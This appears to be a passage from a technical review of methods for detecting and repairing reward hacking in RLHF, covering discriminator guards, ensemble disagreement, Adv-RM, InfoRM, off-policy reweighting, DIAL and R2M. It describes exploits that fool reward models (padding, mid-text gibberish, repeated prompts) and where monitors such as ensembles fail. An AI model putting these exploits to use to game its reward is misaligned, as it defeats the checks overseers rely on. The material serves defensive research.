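1. Save the generator at several points in training, and draw a random sample of outputs from each version. Add extra outputs with very high scores or very low D, and give them less weight when estimating overall rates.
2. Have people label the true score of each output without seeing its source, the scorer's score or the discriminator's result.
3. Record the scorer's score s and the discriminator's log-odds h for each output, and put s on the same scale as the new labels.
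4. Compute the error, s minus the new label, and correlate it with h. Use the signed error, because an optimiser seeks out overestimates.

The guard needs a negative correlation, which means that the scorer overrates unfamiliar outputs more. But a negative correlation can be misleading. Suppose the score s is the true score plus independent noise of the same variance, and the discriminator merely flags high scores, so that h = −s. The correlation between h and the error is then −0.71, although h contains no information beyond s. The effects that Lee and colleagues describe could produce a pattern like this.

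A regression avoids the problem:

true score = a + b · s + c · h + remaining error.

The coefficient c shows whether familiar outputs are better than unfamiliar ones with the same score. If c is positive, the guard adds information. If c is near zero, the guard penalises unfamiliar outputs for no benefit, and if c is negative, it penalises the better ones. In the example with h = −s, the regression can't separate the two effects because the discriminator adds nothing to the score. Adding length and topic to the regression would show whether the discriminator does more than a simple count could. Engineers should also check each type of task separately, because a guard may appear to work only because it flags every output on a task where the scorer is poor.

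With 400 labels, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.05, so a true correlation of 0.2 would be easy to detect. Noisy labels reduce the measured correlation. If two people's labels for the same outputs correlate at only 0.5, a true correlation of 0.3 between h and quality will appear as about 0.21. The general readers in the writing study agreed so little that a test using one label per output from them would miss all but the strongest effects.

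The new labels also have to come from a better source than the old ones. If the original annotators rewarded padding, asking them again would make the scorer look accurate on padded answers. Expert review, laboratory measurements or checks of individual facts can expose an error that the scorer and its training labels share. Engineers should repeat the test late in training, because by then the generator's outputs will trigger scoring errors that its early outputs did not.

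## Other signals that a score cannot be trusted

Most discriminators compare outputs without examining how the scorer produced its scores. Engineers can also look for signs of trouble in the scoring itself, such as several scorers disagreeing about an answer or an answer producing unusual activations inside a single scorer. A different approach is to retrain the scorer to make it more accurate on the generator's new outputs.

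| Signal | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | Reference data and recent generated outputs | Outputs that are more common from the generator than in the reference data | Wrong scores on familiar outputs, and faults that were absent from its training data |
| Disagreement between scorers | Two or more scorers | Outputs on which the scorers extrapolate differently | Errors that all the scorers share |
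| Distance in the scorer's internal space | The scorer's activations on a sample of ordinary outputs | Outputs with unusual activations | Wrong scores on outputs with ordinary activations |

### Disagreement between scorers

Engineers can train K reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, or on different parts of the data. They rescale each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The disagreement about an answer y to a prompt x is then

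U(x, y) = the standard deviation of r₁(x, y), …, r_K(x, y).

Where labels are plentiful, training on them makes the models in an ensemble agree. Elsewhere each model extrapolates differently, so a large disagreement U between their scores suggests an unfamiliar answer. A common guard subtracts a multiple of U from the average score. This guard works from the first step of optimisation because it doesn't have to learn from generated outputs.

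Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested how well U, the disagreement between reward models, tracks quality. They trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the same labels, changing only the order of the data. The labels came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which stood in for the true score. On ordinary answers from the starting model, the correlation between disagreement and the true score was −0.05, so penalising disagreement there would mostly add noise. On answers from another language model trained to exploit one of the two reward models, the correlation was −0.70.

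Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to search for such exploits. For a target model r₁ and a comparison model r₂, the search earns

r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y), provided that r₁(x, y) > T(x),

where T(x) is the target's average score for the starting model's answers to the same prompt. Answers below this threshold earn much less. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so once an answer passes the threshold, the search mainly tries to lower the comparison model's score. With equal weights, the search could also succeed by finding good answers that both models rate highly but to different degrees. The success rate then fell from 93% to 16%.

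This design probably explains part of the −0.70 correlation. The target's scores for these answers are all fairly high, so disagreement grows mainly when the comparison model's score falls. The correlation therefore largely measures how well the comparison model judges answers that the target scores too highly.

In this experiment, an attack succeeded if the target gave an above-average score to an answer whose true score was at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on 93% of training prompts and all test prompts. Simply optimising against the target for three times the useful number of steps succeeded on less than 3%. The two reward models differed only in the order of their training data, so many exploits seem to depend on chance details of a particular training run.

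Adv-RM also found exploits in three leading public reward models. Human annotators judged the higher-scoring answer worse in 100% of pairs for the 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for the 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for the 340-billion-parameter model. The exploits included answers that repeated the prompt, contained gibberish in the middle of a long text or had no punctuation. A discriminator trained on such answers should recognise them easily. An automatic judge confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, so replacing human annotators with a language model could leave many exploits undetected.

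Bukharin and colleagues then use the exploits to repair the target reward model. They keep only answers whose disagreement is far above the normal range. Each new training pair has an exploit as the rejected answer and an above-average answer from the starting model as the preferred one. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, retrain the reward model from scratch and search again. After two rounds, the search no longer finds exploits.

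A language model trained with this reward model stayed better than its starting version for two to three times as many steps as one trained with a conventional reward model. In the experiment with a known true score, this reward model worked at least as well as an ensemble's average score, with or without a penalty for disagreement. The highest true score rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that the decline came later. Adding many more exploits made the results worse, perhaps because the exploits were too similar. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard training.

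No person checks the new pairs, so a good answer that the reward models happen to disagree on would enter the training data as a bad one. The annotators' results for the two larger public models suggest that this could affect up to about a fifth of the pairs. There are only 1,000 pairs, so people could check them all.

### Why scorers can agree on a wrong score

A simple way to describe reward model k's score is

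r_k = true score + b + e_k,

where b is an error that all the models share and e_k is specific to one model. Disagreement measures only the spread of the e_k. Suppose the annotators overrated padding, and five reward models overrate a padded answer by 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 points. Their standard deviation is 0.06, although the average error is a full point. Training more models on the same labels would reduce the effect of e_k on the average score, but it wouldn't change b.

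Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss an answer that every reward model overrates. They also cite earlier studies in which ensembles slowed reward hacking but did not prevent it. A discriminator may do somewhat better here because it can detect a sharp rise in padding even when the reward models agree. But disagreement among the reward models can flag a familiar answer that the discriminator would pass, for instance when similar answers had contradictory labels.

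Engineers can also test for weaknesses they already suspect. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes labelled pairs of answers, introduces changes such as typing errors or a different format, and measures how far each change lowers the reward model's confidence in the preferred answer. To check whether an average drop could be due to chance, it randomly flips the signs of the individual drops many times and counts how often the average is as large. It repeats this for ten kinds of change and corrects for the number of tests. This method would count a fall in confidence from 0.95 to 0.6 as a weakness, while an accuracy test would miss it because the ranking is still right. The result applies to a type of input, so it can't serve as a guard for single answers.

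### Distance in the scorer's internal space

InfoRM, the method in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, needs only one reward model. It encodes each answer as a noisy vector s of 128 or 256 numbers and predicts the reward from s alone. Training favors agreement with the human choices and penalizes the KL divergence between the distribution of s and a standard normal distribution. The penalty limits how much information s can carry, which encourages the model to keep only what helps predict preferences.

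The alarm then works as follows:

1. Compute s for a sample of the starting model's answers, and record the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
2. For each new answer, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance, d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
3. Convert d² to a p-value, the probability that an ordinary answer would be at least as far from the mean.
4. Flag answers with a p-value below 0.01, and track the share of flagged answers during training.

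The covariance matrix adjusts for how much each feature normally varies. A deviation of 1 is trivial for a feature with a standard deviation of 10 but extreme for one with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the starting model's vectors follow a multivariate bell curve, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each number in s. With 128 numbers, ordinary answers have an average d² of 128, and 1% exceed about 168.

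InfoRM's developers tested the alarm with four language models and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled an answer as hacked if it was highly repetitive, refused without good reason or strayed far from the question. Hacked answers were much further from the mean than other answers, and the share of outliers rose sharply as hacked answers appeared during training. The evidence is mainly plots, so it is hard to compare with the Auditor's AUC and error rates. The labelled faults are also easy to spot, so the alarm may do worse on a fluent answer with a factual error.

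The p-values are approximate. InfoRM removes outlying answers from the reference sample so that the rest fit a bell curve more closely. This reduces the measured variation and increases the distances of new answers, so the alarm may flag more than 1% of ordinary answers.

Compression seems essential, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal space did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. The choice of distance measure also mattered. In InfoRM's compressed space, neither Euclidean distance nor the angle between vectors clearly separated hacked answers from other answers.

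Engineers can also subtract a multiple of the distance d from the reward. InfoRM's developers justify this for a reward that is a weighted sum of the features, θᵀs. Suppose the labels narrow the true weights θ to a region around the learned weights θ̂, given by (θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) ≤ B. The lowest true reward consistent with the labels is then

θ̂ᵀs − √B · √(sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s).

The second term is a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from zero, but the method measures the distance from μ. The argument relies on the labelled answers having come from the starting model. In the experiments, however, the starting model learned from one collection of conversations, and the human comparisons came from two others. The distance therefore measures how unusual an answer is for the starting model, which may differ from how unfamiliar the answer is to the scorer.

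The distance penalty contributed little to InfoRM's advantage over ensembles. With Llama-2-7B on prompts that test helpfulness, training with the compressed reward model alone beat an ensemble with a disagreement penalty in 48.7% of comparisons and lost in 15.6%. With the distance penalty added, it won 50.3% and lost 15.9%. The penalty helped more on prompts that test harmlessness, where training with the compressed reward model alone still led to some hacking. On those prompts, the version with the penalty won 39.2% of comparisons against the version without it and lost 16.3%.

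### How distance differs from a discriminator

The distance needs only ordinary answers, so engineers can use it before optimisation begins, whereas a discriminator has to learn from samples of generated outputs. Because the distance depends only on how unusual an answer is for the starting model, it can also flag an output that is rare in both the reference data and the generator's outputs, which a density ratio might miss.

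However, the distance gives no special weight to the direction the generator is moving in. Suppose the vectors have 128 independent features and the generator shifts one of them by three standard deviations. The average d² rises only from 128 to 137, so the test at p = 0.01 flags about 4% of the shifted answers. A discriminator trained on enough of these answers would learn which feature had changed and could separate them from ordinary answers with about 93% accuracy.

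InfoRM predicts the reward from the latent representation s alone, so changing an answer can raise its score only by changing s. But s can change without becoming an outlier. For example, if the starting model often pads its answers and the reward model overrates padding, a padded answer can score higher than it should while its s remains within the ordinary range.

### Reweighting old comparisons

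Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the density ratio to repair the scorer. They retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, but give more weight to answers that the current generator would be likely to produce. For a comparison between answers a and b, the weight is

w = π(a) π(b) / [π₀(a) π₀(b)],

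where π is the current generator and π₀ the starting model. The method can compute w exactly from the two models' probabilities. If the labelled answers came from an unknown source, engineers would have to estimate the ratio, for example with a discriminator.

Reweighting is useful when the reward model is too simple to fit people's preferences everywhere. A straight line fitted to a curve, for example, can be accurate at either end but not both. The weights improve the fit for answers the generator now produces but worsen it for answers it no longer produces. In a two-dimensional example with a very small reward model, reweighting let the generator approach the best solution, while standard training stalled.

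Large weights make the estimate unreliable. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the retrained model's loss on the current generator's answers exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most

W · [4ℜ + C √((2/N) log(2/δ))].

Here W is the largest possible weight, N is the number of comparisons, C is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and ℜ is a measure of the reward model's flexibility that shrinks as N grows. The bound loosens in proportion to W.

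The useful data run out quickly as the generator moves away from the labelled outputs. Suppose 10,000 labelled outputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the generator's outputs have shifted by two standard deviations. After weighting, the sample is equivalent to about 183 equally weighted outputs. At three standard deviations, it is equivalent to about one. The KL divergence is then only 4.5 nats, while the runs that Ackermann and colleagues plot reach tens of nats. The theory still applies because every answer has some probability under the starting model, but the labelled sample may contain no relevant answers.

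Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights. They first replace the denominator with a mixture of 90% of the old density and 10% of the new one, which limits the weight to 10. They then raise the weight to the power of 0.001. The largest possible weight becomes 1.002, and a pair that is e⁵⁰ times less likely under the current generator still gets a weight of 0.95. Retraining therefore uses almost the same training signal as before.

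The method nevertheless improved results. It retrains the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and measures the KL penalty from the current generator rather than the original one. A summarisation test with a 1-billion-parameter model used another reward model as the true score. On that score, the generated summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard training, 71.4% after one retraining and 73.6% after two. With a different 1.5-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6% on summaries, but only from 66.1% to 69.5% on chatbot answers.

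Most of this gain may come from the change to the KL penalty. In a comparison with a single random seed, standard training reached 59.6%. Changing the KL penalty without retraining the reward model reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% after one retraining and 71.7% after two. Retraining may also help because it produces a reward model with different errors, so exploits of the old one stop working. The Adv-RM experiments make this plausible, since changing only the order of the data had a similar effect. The published ablations don't include a run that retrains the reward model with equal weights, which would show whether the density ratio contributes anything.

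### Making the scorer's features alike

DIAL, which Wu and Choudhury (2025) introduce in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, uses a critic to repair the reward model. It starts with labelled comparisons of answers from one source (the old answers) and unlabelled answers from another (the new ones). The same language model turns both into features. The critic learns to distinguish the old answers' features from those of the new answers, much as in GABO. The language model learns to make the two sets indistinguishable to the critic, while a separate output learns to predict the human preferences from the old answers' features. If this works, what the reward model has learned from the old answers also applies to the new ones.

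The table gives accuracy in choosing the preferred answer, except in the last row, which gives the rank correlation with human scores.

| Old data → new data | Old labels only | DIAL | New labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice, English → Korean | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Legal advice, formal → informal | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Safety, 10 comparisons → full dataset | 0.845 | 0.920 | 1.00 |
| Student writing, short passages → full essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

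DIAL almost matched training on new labels when only the language or style changed and the content stayed the same. For essays, it closed only about 14% of the gap. A simpler method that never used the essays in training reached 0.562. Judging an essay requires assessing its overall structure, and labels for short passages provide little information about that.

Wu and Choudhury also used DIAL during reinforcement learning, where the new answers came from the latest version of the generator. The task was to answer harmless questions that sounded dangerous and refuse dangerous ones. Over three random seeds, the true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model and was higher on held-out prompts. This is encouraging, but choosing between answering and refusing leaves less room for reward hacking than open-ended writing does.

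A bound like the one for critics in design search supports DIAL in theory. Under this bound, the error on new answers can exceed the error on old ones by at most a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the two sets. DIAL reduces the distance between the answers' features, because training can't change the distance between the answers themselves. This helps only if the features still contain the information that determines the true preference.

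Matching the features can also pair good old answers with bad new ones. In Wu and Choudhury's example, the old task is to find the vegetable among fruits and the new task is to find the fruit among vegetables. A reward model could match the two sets while giving fruits in one task the same features as vegetables in the other, or while learning the wrong rule, "not fruit".

Reward hacking makes this problem worse. Half the answers in the labelled comparisons are preferred and half are rejected. Suppose only 10% of the generator's new answers are good. If their features match those of the labelled answers perfectly, half of the new answers must have features like those of preferred answers. At least 40% of the new answers are then bad but score well under the reward model, and a discriminator that used the matched features could not detect them.

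### When repair needs new labels

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model throughout training without more human labels. R2M gives the reward model access to the generator's internal activations. After each training step, R2M trains a small part of the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each prompt over the lowest-scoring one. R2M raised win rates on a chatbot benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points over standard training.

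R2M's updates adapt the reward model to the generator as it changes, but they add no new judgements of quality. If an exploit already has the highest score, R2M treats it as the preferred answer. R2M also trains the reward model to spread its scores further apart, which could make it more confident in the wrong ranking.

If annotators overrated padding, reweighting their comparisons preserves the mistake, and so does matching features to them, as DIAL does. The main experiments on reweighting can't reveal this problem, because the same reward model provided the training labels and the final grades. When the old labels are wrong, or the generator produces a kind of answer that nobody has labelled, engineers need new labels. Disagreement, distance and a discriminator can help them choose which outputs to label first, such as those with high scores and strong signs of unfamiliarity.

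### Comparisons with discriminators

The papers on Adv-RM, InfoRM, off-policy correction and DIAL don't compare their methods with a discriminator used as a guard. In Beigi and colleagues' tests, the Auditor's gate reduced reward hacking more than the InfoRM and ensemble baselines, but neither baseline used distance or disagreement to lower the rewards of individual answers.

A fair comparison would use the same labels, starting model and number of optimisation steps for every method, and measure the true score throughout. It would also need to give each method the same budget. Adv-RM takes three times as much computing as standard training, and the money for the extra computing could instead pay for a larger discriminator, more reward models in an ensemble or more human labels.
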